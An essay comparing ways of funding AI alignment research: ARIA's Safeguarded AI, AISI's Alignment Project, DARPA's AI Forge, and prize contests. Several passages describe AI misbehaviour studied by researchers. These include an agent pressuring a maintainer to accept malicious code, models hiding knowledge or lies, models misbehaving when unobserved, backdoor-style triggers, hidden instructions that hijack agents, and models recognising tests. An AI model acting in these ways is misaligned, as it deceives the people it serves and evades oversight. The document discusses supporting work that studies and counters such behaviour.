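The case for the cancellation is good. Public money is hard to justify for work that companies will do anyway, and Dalrymple's forecast has held up well so far. Ammann's letter describes how the Lean FRO, a group that develops the proof-checking language Lean, used general-purpose AI to rewrite a common compression program in Lean and prove that decompression always restores the original file. The AI had no special training in proving theorems, and the £18 million would have paid for such training. ARIA also moved quickly, whereas NSF made two rounds of awards under a solicitation that its own grant-holders had outgrown by early 2025.

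The forecast creates a problem for the new plan, because if companies' models will soon be excellent at proofs, the companies may build good proof tools themselves. ARIA can reply that no company has much reason to maintain free tools for everyone, and that eight-week cycles let it change targets as AI improves. Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train their next models on the tools, which he calls a "win-win", although this could make those models more capable at public expense.

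There is also a good case that the programme drifted. A verified SSH server is equally secure against a criminal or a misaligned AI, but it does not change what an AI pursues. It also would not have stopped the agent that AISI caught pressing a software maintainer to accept malicious code. In its call, ARIA excludes social engineering and attacks through the software supply chain, and estimates that the purely technical attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

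Some of the work is still relevant to alignment. Verified barriers could help contain an AI agent, and the programme still funds research on how a few people can supervise many agents. But the revised thesis mostly leaves alignment to others. It lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030", an assumption that the programme was meant to make less necessary in 2024.

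ARIA was probably right to cancel the award and to doubt that governments would agree on gatekeepers. But it didn't have to spend the money on verification as a result. It could have funded work on debate, or a search for approaches that don't need international agreement. However, its director, its specialist and most of its teams knew formal mathematics, and secure software had a measurable goal, which alignment lacks. Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive after the cancellation, had run the DARPA programme that ARIA cites as its best evidence that verified software can withstand expert attack.

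Ministers could not easily have ordered ARIA to stay with alignment. The same independence let ARIA correct course quickly, which is a reason not to want ministers to give such orders. A government that relies on an agency like this for alignment research has to accept that a director may decide to do something else. It should also stop counting the full £59 million as alignment funding.

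## What happens when governments, companies and defence agencies fund alignment together?

While Safeguarded AI was moving towards secure software, ARIA also put money into the Alignment Project, a fund devoted entirely to alignment. AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, AI companies and philanthropists. It works mostly like a council's directed call, except that AISI helps applicants rewrite their proposals and pays them by milestone, as an ARPA-style agency might.

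The following June, DARPA and NSF invited American universities to join AI Forge, which offers year-long awards for work on problems the agencies drew up with AI companies and national security officials. In both programmes, some organisations that influence the research also have a stake in its findings.

### Who paid for the Alignment Project

The first funders included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and UKRI. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several smaller private funders had joined. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the new funding at £12 million and the total at £27 million. OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) was nearly half of the new funding and a fifth of the total.

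AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, which suggests the later funders nearly doubled the size of the round. This estimate is rough, partly because some of the support may be computing time rather than cash.

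### What AISI asked for

Every project had to address one of two problems. The first, which researchers call control, is how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. After the July 2026 incident, for example, a control researcher might build a monitor that blocks an agent's messages to a software maintainer, while someone working on the second problem might look for a way to train agents never to send such messages.

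Within these two problems, AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges narrower questions by discipline, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that an economist or a psychologist can go straight to the relevant part. Some disciplines get much more detail than others, which AISI says mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators have worked on, not what matters most. Applicants may not have believed that, since detailed questions are easier to write proposals about and AISI would also be judging relevance.

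AISI welcomed ideas outside its list if they addressed either problem, and it referred applicants to the agendas of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on control. Researchers therefore had far more choice than under NSF's call for safe learning-enabled systems. AISI also didn't require experiments with a real system, so theorists could compete.

AISI judged the first outlines on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. A feasible project had a clear method and a realistic budget, and an innovative one promised more than an incremental improvement. An actionable project had tangible outputs, a plan for getting them used and some thought for what companies or regulators need.

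Actionability is an awkward criterion for theorists. If a group set out to learn whether anyone can repair debate, its most useful result might be a proof that nobody can. The proof would save other researchers years of work, but no company could put it into practice, so reviewers could disagree about whether it counts as an output.

None of the five criteria concerns whether the work would happen anyway. AISI did consider this in an earlier scheme, the Challenge Fund, which pays up to £200,000 for projects on AI misuse and security. According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The question matters more for alignment, because the case for public money depends on not funding work that companies will do themselves. OpenAI or Anthropic could help answer it, since each knows what its own researchers are doing.

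### From 800 outlines to 60 grants

Applicants first sent an outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. Eight hundred outlines at full length would total almost a million words. AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome one week after the deadline, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. It may well have taken longer, since it announced the winners three months after its last scheduled decision date.

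At this stage, AISI itself rejected seven in eight applicants, based on about three pages from each team. This was by far the largest cut. AISI had promised an independent panel only for full applications, so the panel never saw the roughly 700 applications rejected here.

Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full application with a "research sponsor", an expert whom AISI assigned. Sponsors helped with the budget, the plan of work and the theory of change, which explains how the project would eventually make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full applications. Sponsors could not sit on the panel that judged them.

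Suppose a complexity theorist proposes three years of work on the tangled arguments that Beth Barnes's judges could not evaluate. The sponsor might suggest shortening the project, adding a test with language models and including a paragraph on how a company would use the theorem. This could be good advice, and a theorist who has never written about alignment might have no chance of funding without it. But because the sponsor works for the organisation that runs the fund, the theorist would find the advice hard to refuse even if the test with language models was a distraction.

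Keeping sponsors off the panel stops them from scoring proposals they helped to write. It doesn't prevent a subtler influence, since 101 teams revised their plans with help from one institute and its network. NSF's applicants had no such help, so their proposals were probably rougher but showed more clearly what they themselves thought worth doing.

### Paid a month late

AISI pays its grant-holders monthly in arrears, after they report progress against agreed milestones, so teams must spend their own money first. If a small nonprofit spends £30,000 a month and AISI takes another month to check each report, the nonprofit needs about £60,000 in the bank to stay solvent. A university can easily cover that. AISI may pay one instalment in advance in exceptional cases, but the nonprofit would have to argue that its case is exceptional.

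Milestones also suit some kinds of research better than others. An experimental group can promise a data set in March and a trained model in June, but a mathematician may work for five months without a result before finding a proof. AISI agrees on the milestones and the frequency of monitoring with each team before the award, so a mathematician's milestones could include, for example, a written account of the approaches that failed.

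The guidance restricts publication much less than it restricts spending. Applicants must explain how they will share their findings, and they send AISI a final report at the end. The process doesn't require a funder to approve papers. Any such condition would have to appear in the funding agreement each team signs.

### Three of the projects

AISI chose three of the 60 projects to illustrate their range, so these examples are a poor guide to the typical grant.

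The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design to AI. Mechanism design is the study of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead self-interested people to behave as the designer wants. One of their subjects is memory. An employer cannot make a clerk forget which transactions the auditors check, but the operator of an AI system can delete that knowledge from the system, so rules that fail with people might work with machines.

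At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Many different models can fit the same training data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will produce. Silverstein helped to develop an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works on large models, researchers might be able to steer training towards aligned models, though they would still need a way to identify them. The project will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which companies would welcome whether or not it helps with alignment.

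The third grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue goals. The system also tracks where its information came from, to help it separate facts from opinions.

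Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. When AISI announced the grant, it named him as LawZero's founder but didn't mention his seat on the board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, AISI's guidance gives the board no part in choosing projects, and LawZero's proposal may have deserved the money. But AISI should have said whether Bengio stayed out of the decision.

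All three projects have leaders in North America. AISI's choice makes sense if the aim is to solve alignment, since Britain benefits from a solution wherever someone finds it, though a fund meant to build up British universities would have chosen differently. Ministers may find the choice harder to defend when British physicists are losing their grants.

### OpenAI's £5.6 million

OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not "influence the existing process" and only lets AISI fund more of the projects it has already vetted. The timing supports this, since applications closed five months before OpenAI's announcement and few applicants can have written with OpenAI in mind. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant.

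OpenAI's reasons for giving are close to the argument for public funding. It wants outsiders to explore ideas that fit no company's plans, particularly work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop working as models grow. OpenAI relies on those methods, so funding this work is an inexpensive hedge against their failure. It also earns goodwill from a government that tests OpenAI's models.

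AISI's guidance, however, gives funders more power than OpenAI says it used. Each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and AISI considers these reviews in its final decision. OpenAI's statement covers only its own role, but Anthropic and Amazon, which joined before anyone had applied, had the same right to score. AISI's account of the first round mentions the expert reviewers and the moderation board but no scores from funders, so the funders may never have used this right.

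How much this right matters depends on how the money is divided. Suppose a panel approves ten projects, ranks them, and finds that each costs £1 million. The government has £3 million and a company has £2 million. If they pool the money, the top five projects win. If the company picks its own two, the result depends on which it likes:

| The company picks | The government funds | Projects in the top five that lose |
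|---|---|---|
| First and second | Third, fourth and fifth | None |
| Fourth and ninth | First, second and third | Fifth |
| Ninth and tenth | First, second and third | Fourth and fifth |

In the last case the company funded only work that the panel approved, but the fourth and fifth projects went unfunded while two lower-ranked ones were funded. Those two projects would have gone unfunded without the company too, so its money still paid for two extra pieces of research. The public is worse off only if the government gave less because the company was giving, or if the panel's ranking was right and pooling the money was a realistic alternative.

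AISI turned down 41 shortlisted projects, so funders' preferences could have affected which ones were chosen, though this doesn't show that they narrowed the range of approaches. NSF avoided this influence in 2023 by letting Open Philanthropy read proposals and reviews but not help choose the winners. AISI could adopt the same rule and pool the money, though some funders might give less if they had no say. It could also publish any scores that funders submit, so that outsiders could check OpenAI's statement.

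Future funding rounds would be harder to protect from a donor's influence. A fund that gets a fifth of its money from one company has a reason to keep that company happy, even if nobody from the company mentions a proposal. If a grant-holder shows that one of OpenAI's main safety methods does not work, whether OpenAI gives again will be better evidence of its intentions than any statement made in advance.

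UKRI's contribution is also unusual, because its money normally goes through councils that the Haldane principle shields from ministers, but here it goes into a fund run by part of a government department. This does not obviously break any rule, since the principle limits what ministers can tell UKRI to do, and UKRI seems free to join such a fund. The independent panel also provides the kind of expert evaluation that the 2017 Act describes. But UKRI's money has less protection from ministers in this fund than it would have in a council.

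### The second round

When AISI announced the first grants in February 2026, both it and the government's press release said applications for the next round would open that summer. The fund's web page, *The Alignment Project*, now says AISI is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant programmes.

The page gives no reason. Money may not have been the only constraint, since the process needs experts to sponsor about a hundred proposals and AISI has lost alignment researchers, including Irving. The £120 million that the government promised AISI in October 2026 is for the whole institute. Some of it could pay for alignment grants, but it would be premature to count it as alignment funding until AISI opens a call.

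The change was hardest on the 41 teams that had spent four weeks on full applications and narrowly missed funding. They had stronger proposals, a good idea of what AISI wanted and a public promise of another chance within months. ARIA at least paid its applicants for the plans it did not read. A funder that asks for this much work in advance should be cautious about announcing a second round it may not run.

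### AI Forge's agenda

AI Forge began with a sentence in *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's July 2025 AI strategy. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which is an AI system's ability to keep working properly under attack. DARPA's partners were to be NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests companies' models for national security risks.

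In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's web page of the same name describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

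In January 2026 the three agencies held a workshop to choose the problems. DARPA lists the participants as eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. The list does not mention universities, which were to do all the research. In June DARPA published the resulting 15 challenges, five for each subject in the Action Plan.

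Part of this is clearly alignment research. The control challenges include models that learn a goal their operators didn't intend, and agents that must be contained because nobody can be sure what their goals are. Much of the robustness work instead deals with hostile people, a subject NSF had excluded from its own safety programme three years earlier.

AI Forge is more like one of Rothschild's contracts than a grant for research on debate, because the security agencies are customers who expect to use the results and have a fair idea of what they need. An agency that wants to put an AI agent on a classified network can say which information must never leave the network, but it is less able to say what research would keep a superhuman model honest, and has less immediate reason to ask.

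The companies get influence over standards as well as research. DARPA tells them that taking part will help them win credibility in national security and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. If the government later buys only AI that passes certain tests, a company that helped design those tests could gain far more from that work than from choosing a few grants.

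DARPA seems to be keeping to its plan of revising the challenges every six months. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, lists nine challenges under four headings for the second cycle in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. The new heading is assurance, meaning evidence that people can keep relying on a system as conditions change. Frequent revision should keep the agenda relevant, but each project lasts a year, so the list will usually have changed twice by the time a team finishes.

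### One entry per university

DARPA first asked universities to describe what they could do, and gave them three weeks. Nearly 130 replied. The 129 institutions listed in GovSignals' *About AI Forge* include MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, along with many that rarely appear in accounts of AI research, though not Stanford or Princeton. The selection then has five steps:

1. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the competition, sends the call to universities in the forum.
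2. Each university may enter one five-page abstract on one challenge.
3. A governing council invites some of the teams to a pitch day, where their leaders present the proposals.
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each university.
5. The teams work for 12 months and demonstrate their results to the council.

The second step leaves much of the selection to the universities. Carnegie Mellon could probably produce a dozen good proposals, but it gets one entry, the same as a college with two AI researchers. The rule spreads opportunities widely and limits how much the council has to read, but it also keeps some of the best ideas from reaching the council. Researchers can partly get round the limit by joining another university's bid. If a university sends several abstracts by mistake, the council considers only the first that meets the rules.

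A DARPA programme manager normally picks the projects. Matthew Marge manages AI Forge, but a council picks its projects, which is closer to how a research council works. GovSignals names 13 government sponsors of the programme, and all except NSF and CAISI are defence or intelligence organisations. GovSignals doesn't name the council's members, so applicants cannot easily tell whether scientists or military personnel will judge their proposals.

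DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the notice inviting universities to respond, put awards at between $750,000 and $3 million or more. The first cycle capped them at $1.5 million, including overheads but not cloud computing. That cap is generous for one year and about two and a half times the Alignment Project's average grant. But a university can't easily hire a good researcher for only 12 months, and a doctoral student needs several years. The awards will suit groups that already have the staff and can move them onto a new problem quickly.

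Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead an AI Forge project. Other foreigners can take part, even as technical leads, but they need approval before the pitch stage. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification, a form and two identity documents. A Canadian professor who works at Berkeley on a visa could lead a team funded by the Alignment Project but not one funded by AI Forge.

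The rules on results are surprisingly open for a defence programme. Teams should release what they make under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change it. Their work must also qualify as fundamental research, the US government's term for research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. However, in its notice DARPA asked universities which contract terms slow them down and gave publication restrictions as an example, so some universities may still find such restrictions in their subcontracts.

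Some alignment researchers will not want to work for the military. An AI system that reliably does what its operator intends is safer in one sense, but it can also be a better weapon. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, however, the people who shared Marge's letter to universities on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, called the programme a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use. Refusing military funding has a limited effect, because armed forces can read published alignment research whoever paid for it.

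The first cycle had closed to applicants by late August, when GovSignals promised a new schedule in its *AI Forge Research Forum*. At about the same time, the programme's site showed no active projects. The programme aims to move at the speed of AI, but by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, the agencies had not publicly named any winners. They may have chosen some and still be negotiating subcontracts.

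### Where companies have a say

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problems? | AISI, though applicants could suggest others | DARPA, NSF and CAISI, with AI companies and national security agencies |
| Who chose the projects? | AISI, with outside reviewers and a panel; funders could add their own scores | A governing council, after each university had picked one entry |
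| Who may publish? | Grant-holders; the guidance gives funders no veto | The teams, under the rules for fundamental research |
| Who could not apply? | People without an eligible organisation behind them | National laboratories in any role; anyone outside US universities and military academies as lead applicant; most foreigners as project leaders |
| Public awards by early December 2026 | 60 | None |

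Most of the suspicion about company money concerns the choice of projects, in the second row. OpenAI said publicly that it had no influence over which projects AISI chose, and a company that scores proposals could tip a close decision. Setting the agenda, in the first row, probably matters more. A company that helps write the agenda can keep a question off it, and nobody will see the proposals that researchers would otherwise have written.

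There is no evidence that any company steered the agenda of DARPA's workshop toward its own interests, and government agencies there outnumbered companies by about two to one. The companies know things about frontier models that nobody else does, so an agenda written without them might well have been worse. But they had an obvious interest in problems whose solutions they could sell to the government, and less interest in asking whether their main safety methods will fail, a question academics at the workshop might have raised.

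The Alignment Project invites applicants to propose something that isn't on its list, a simple protection that AI Forge lacks. DARPA could copy it by reserving one award in each cycle for a problem that a university thinks the agencies and companies have missed. At the first cycle's cap, that would cost at most $3 million a year plus computing, and the proposals would give DARPA new ideas for its next revision.

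## Can a prize buy alignment research?

AISI and the council that runs AI Forge both have to pick researchers before there is any research to judge. With a challenge prize, the funder doesn't have to make that choice but must say in advance what would count as success, which is the hardest part in alignment.

### What the funder has to know

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) uses a formal model to compare patents, prizes and research contracts when researchers know more than the government does about the cost and prospects of their work. Under a contract, the government needs that knowledge to decide how much research to buy, whereas a prize lets researchers use their own knowledge to decide whether to try. But a generous prize can attract too many researchers, because each one enters without taking into account that this lowers everyone else's chance of winning.

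A prize suits a funder who can state a goal and check whether someone has met it, but doesn't know who can reach it or how. The funder also doesn't need to supervise anyone. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) points out that a sponsor who reimburses researchers' costs may end up paying for a beach trip disguised as a conference.

They also criticise models like Wright's for assuming that everyone knows equally well how to turn money into knowledge, when a good idea may occur to only one person. If the funder knows what it needs, it can publish a performance standard and offer a "targeted" prize. If it doesn't, it can offer a "blue-sky" prize and let judges decide afterwards which work merits it. A blue-sky prize can reward an idea that nobody thought to ask for, but also a useless one.

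Entrants must also trust the funder to pay. In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but, after a bitter dispute over the conditions, had to wait until 1773 for part of the money.

Setting the amount is difficult too. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) consider the information this requires a main drawback of rewards, and they favour letting innovators choose between a reward and a patent. Companies would have a similar choice with an alignment prize, since they could always keep their methods secret. John Hyatt invented celluloid to win a billiard-ball maker's prize for an ivory substitute, then patented it because the patent looked more valuable. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan studied several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, and found that inventors of marketable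 things typically skipped the prizes and took out patents. This matters less for alignment, because public funding is meant to support work with little commercial value, which a prize can still attract.

### Who would enter for £2 million?

Suppose a government offers £2 million for fixing the tangled-argument flaw in debate. An attempt costs £150,000 and has a one-in-five chance of success. If several teams succeed, the judges draw lots. A team with no rivals would win £400,000 on average, so it should enter. Any prize above £750,000 would attract it. Maurer and Scotchmer make the same calculation for medicines. Fewer than one in five attempts to develop a drug succeed, so a funder that rewards only successes must pay at least five times the average cost of an attempt.

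Rivals make the prize less attractive. If *n* teams enter, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and each team's chance of winning is that figure divided by *n*.

| Teams | Each team's chance of winning | Average winnings | Average profit | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | £400,000 | £250,000 | 20% |
| 5 | 13% | £269,000 | £119,000 | 67% |
| 8 | 10% | £208,000 | £58,000 | 83% |
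| 12 | 8% | £155,000 | £5,000 | 93% |
| 13 | 7% | £145,000 | −£5,000 | 95% |

Twelve teams enter, and whether that is too many depends on how much the repair is worth to the public. If it is worth £4 million, eight teams would be best, because the other four together spend £600,000 to add a chance of success worth about £400,000. A prize of £1.5 million would attract exactly eight teams, but the funder would need to know the teams' costs and chances of success to work that out.

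Attracting too many entrants is probably a minor worry for an alignment prize. A method that prevented even a small part of the harm from a misaligned superintelligence would be worth far more than £4 million, so a funder should worry more about the teams that don't enter.

University groups are the most likely to drop out. With twelve entrants, each team has a 92% chance of losing the £150,000 it spends on the attempt. A large company can afford many such losses, but a university group usually can't afford one, because it has to pay its researchers every month and no bank will lend against an 8% chance of winning. Doubling the prize doesn't help a team that can't pay for the attempt. If six of the twelve teams are university groups and they all drop out without being replaced, the chance that anyone succeeds falls from 93% to 74%.

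A winner-takes-all rule also gives teams a reason to hide partial results from one another, whereas Polanyi's jigsaw-solvers need to see each other's progress. It also pays for only one conclusion. A grant-holder who proves that nobody can repair debate has a good paper, but a prize entrant with the same proof gets nothing unless the funder has promised to pay for an answer either way.

### Ploughs and gold medals

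The best historical evidence comes from prizes for farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) collects the records of competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the Society made 1,986 awards. It tested reapers on working farms at harvest time, and its engineer invented an instrument to measure how hard a horse had to pull each plough.

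The Society might have offered prizes in fields where invention was already picking up, so simply comparing prizes with patents would be misleading. From 1855 to 1872, however, it followed a fixed three-year rotation. It judged equipment for tillage and drainage one year, machines for growing and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and cattle feed in the third. Inventors are unlikely to have had their ideas on the same cycle, so a rise in a category's patents when its turn came was probably due to the prizes.

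Brunt and colleagues found such a rise, and cash prizes and gold medals had larger effects under the rotation than over the whole century. They found no significant sign that inventors were just switching from one kind of machine to another. Patents also rose among agricultural inventors who never competed for the prizes, perhaps because the prizes showed them which problems mattered.

Medals had more effect than money. On average, the cash covered only about a third of the price of one of the winner's machines, but a medal was excellent advertising. An alignment medal might similarly help a young researcher get a job. It would help a company less, unless its customers cared about alignment as much as farmers cared about ploughs.

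In 1877 the Society withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough, and the following year it gave the medal to an improved one. But according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation, the Society also offered £1,000 in 1852 for a fertiliser as good as Peruvian guano at about £5 a ton, and nobody ever won.

The Society also had to pay for trials that produced no winner. Trials cost it about £2,000 a year by 1878, a major reason it later held fewer competitions. A trial for alignment methods would need frontier models, computing time and expert judges, so a prize could be expensive even if nobody won it.

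### Cars, with and without drivers

The Progressive Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for clean cars that could be manufactured commercially and travel 100 miles on the energy in a US gallon of petrol. In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied the contest through observation, interviews and surveys, and found that real prizes had more complicated specifications, incentives and governance than those in economists' models.

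The contest attracted 111 teams with 136 vehicles. According to MIT News, the teams spent far more in total than the purse, and three of them each spent more than they could have won. The sponsor seems to have got a bargain, but most entrants lost money. One couple spent about $125,000 building an electric car in an Illinois barn, according to Scientific American's *Are XPRIZEs the Future of Scientific Discovery and Exploration?* The winners met the contest's target, but it didn't include anything that carmakers wanted. The organisers had hoped that a big carmaker would buy some of the technology, but none did.

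More came of DARPA's driverless car races. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert by itself. The best entry went a little over seven miles, and nobody won the prize. DARPA doubled the prize for 2005, when five vehicles finished and Stanford won. Google later hired leaders of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams to start the project that became Waymo.

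Prizes can still exclude academics, even though universities succeeded in DARPA's races. Stanford's partner, Volkswagen, supplied its car, and few alignment theorists could find a sponsor like that. For its 2007 race through a mock city, DARPA gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance.

DARPA went further with the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. It paid $7 million to seven small companies to help them prepare, $14 million to seven semi-finalists in 2024 and $8.5 million to the top three in 2025, so about 70% of the $29.5 million was paid before the final. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA got the finalists to release their systems as open source.

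These cases probably make prizes look better than they are. The IBM Center for The Business of Government chose three contests for its guide to prize design, including DARPA's car races, because they were widely regarded as successes. A review by Rethink Priorities, a research group, concluded that historical prizes often failed. The farm machinery study is more convincing because it includes the years when nobody won.

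### What alignment prizes have bought

Philanthropists and nonprofits have run several prizes on AI safety, mostly for small sums.

| Prize | Target | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | A way to train a model to report what it knows | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | A task that larger language models do worse | 11 awards of $5,000, from a fund of $250,000 |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | A new test of AI safety | $250,000 |

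The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, ran the first of these contests, on how to get an AI to report what it knows. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI knows what happened, but when someone asks whether the diamond is safe, it might give the answer a person watching the camera would believe. Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why training may not fix this. If people reward the answers they think are true, an honest model and one that tells people what they already believe get the same reward.

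ARC offered up to $50,000 for a training method that would reliably produce an honest model. It judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which the method would produce a model that wasn't honest. An entrant could win without solving the whole problem if their proposal handled the counterexamples ARC already had.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. The average full prize was about $7,800, a low price for a new idea from a stranger. Entrants needed only time to think and write, so lack of money kept out far fewer people than it would in a car race.

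None of the winners solved the problem. ARC went on to study a related mathematical question, how to estimate a quantity sensibly when nobody can prove its value, and described it as central to its approach. Others took a more experimental approach. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the usual method as some variation on asking the model what it thinks. EleutherAI's researchers instead tried to read the answer from the model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared, and could often still recover the right answers from the models' internal activity. Neither line of work obviously came from a winning entry. The prize may have helped more by making the problem well known, much as the farm prizes seem to have influenced inventors who never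 entered.

Larger language models usually do better at almost everything, so the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks where they do worse and offered a top prize of $100,000. They received fewer than a hundred entries and awarded only third prizes. One winning task was to finish a famous quotation with a different last word. Larger models had memorised the quotation better and were more likely to write the original ending.

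Within months, Wei and colleagues at Google tested the 11 winning tasks on a much larger model. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* reported that performance kept falling on only four of them, while on six it fell and then recovered. The organisers were right to hold back the top prize. The contest was still useful because it showed that a trend across small models, including a reassuring one, can reverse in larger models.

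SafeBench, a competition run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for safety tests. Two of the top winners were Cybench, which measures how well models attack computer systems, and AgentDojo, which measures whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. Companies and government institutes have used both. They are good tests, but neither measures alignment. Scores on any safety test may also rise simply because models become more capable.

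Two of the smaller prizes went to work closer to alignment. One went to a test of how much models know about themselves and their situation, including whether someone is testing them. The other went to Poser, a set of 324 pairs of models. One model in each pair always behaves well, while the other misbehaves when it thinks nobody will catch it, and researchers have to tell them apart by examining the models' internals.

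### Britain's public prizes

The British government has offered AI prizes, but for purposes other than alignment research. The Manchester Prize, which DSIT's *Manchester Prize* calls a decade-long commitment, rewards uses of AI for the public good. Its first round focused on energy and the environment, and its second on reaching a net zero energy system. Innovate UK's *The Agentic AI Pioneers Prize* offered a share of £1 million to speed up the use of AI agents for design in manufacturing, health and the creative industries.

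A "challenge fund" isn't necessarily a prize. AISI's Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025 with £5 million, pays grants, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The package of 24 October 2026 includes a £60 million National Cyber Shield, which contains a £25 million challenge fund "to support UK AI and cyber security innovators", according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That description sounds more like grants than a prize.

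EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £15 million for an AI challenge prize in the wider package. It puts the prize outside the four security programmes, alongside money for British AI companies and a chip-design academy, so the prize seems unlikely to target alignment, though £15 million would be more than 50 times what ARC paid out.

The nearest thing to a public contest on misbehaving agents is one challenge in a £100 million UK government procurement competition. The challenge, described in *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, is to help organisations test agents and manage their risks. It is for technology that has moved beyond early research, such as a working monitor, so a theorist with a new idea could not compete.

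### Meeting the measure and missing the point

Suppose 20 teams compete for a prize for training models to lie in fewer than one in 1,000 test conversations. Two teams find methods that make models honest, six find methods that teach models to recognise a test and behave well during it, and the other 12 fail. If the judges pick a winner at random from the eight methods that pass, there is a three-in-four chance that the prize goes to a method that taught a model to hide its lies. This can happen without any cheating, because the six teams may believe that they have made their models honest.

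This is a severe case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Alignment researchers know the problem well. Scott Garrabrant won $5,000 in an early contest, the 2018 AI Alignment Prize, for classifying the ways it can happen. The farm society had an easier job, because a plough works the same way whether or not a judge is watching. Keeping the test questions secret stops teams from training on them, but it doesn't stop a model from noticing that it is being tested.

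The objection rules out a large prize for a low score on a deception test, but it is weaker against other kinds of prize, including ones that have been tried.

Judges can assess why a method works, not only whether it passes a test. ARC's judges did this, and they would have rejected a proposal that relied on people spotting every lie, however well it scored on current models. But ARC both set the problem and decided what counted as a counterexample, so researchers who thought its worst cases were too far-fetched had little chance of winning. A judged prize, like a grant, needs people with good research taste. Prize judges should have an easier job because they see finished work instead of a plan, but the entrants have to fund that work themselves.

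A prize for finding failures needs less judgement. If someone shows that a model deceives people in a certain situation, others can repeat the demonstration, and the model's good behaviour elsewhere doesn't refute it. Organisers can also plant the failure themselves, as DARPA did with software flaws. In 2025 Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not. A government could run the same exercise with a prize, and judges could check each team's answer against the planted objective.

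A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so success would not prove that the method works on real models. Failure would be more informative, since a team that can't find a planted objective is unlikely to find an unknown one. These prizes also pay for detecting problems but not for fixing them. If nobody claims the money, the model may be safe, or the entrants may not have looked in the right place.

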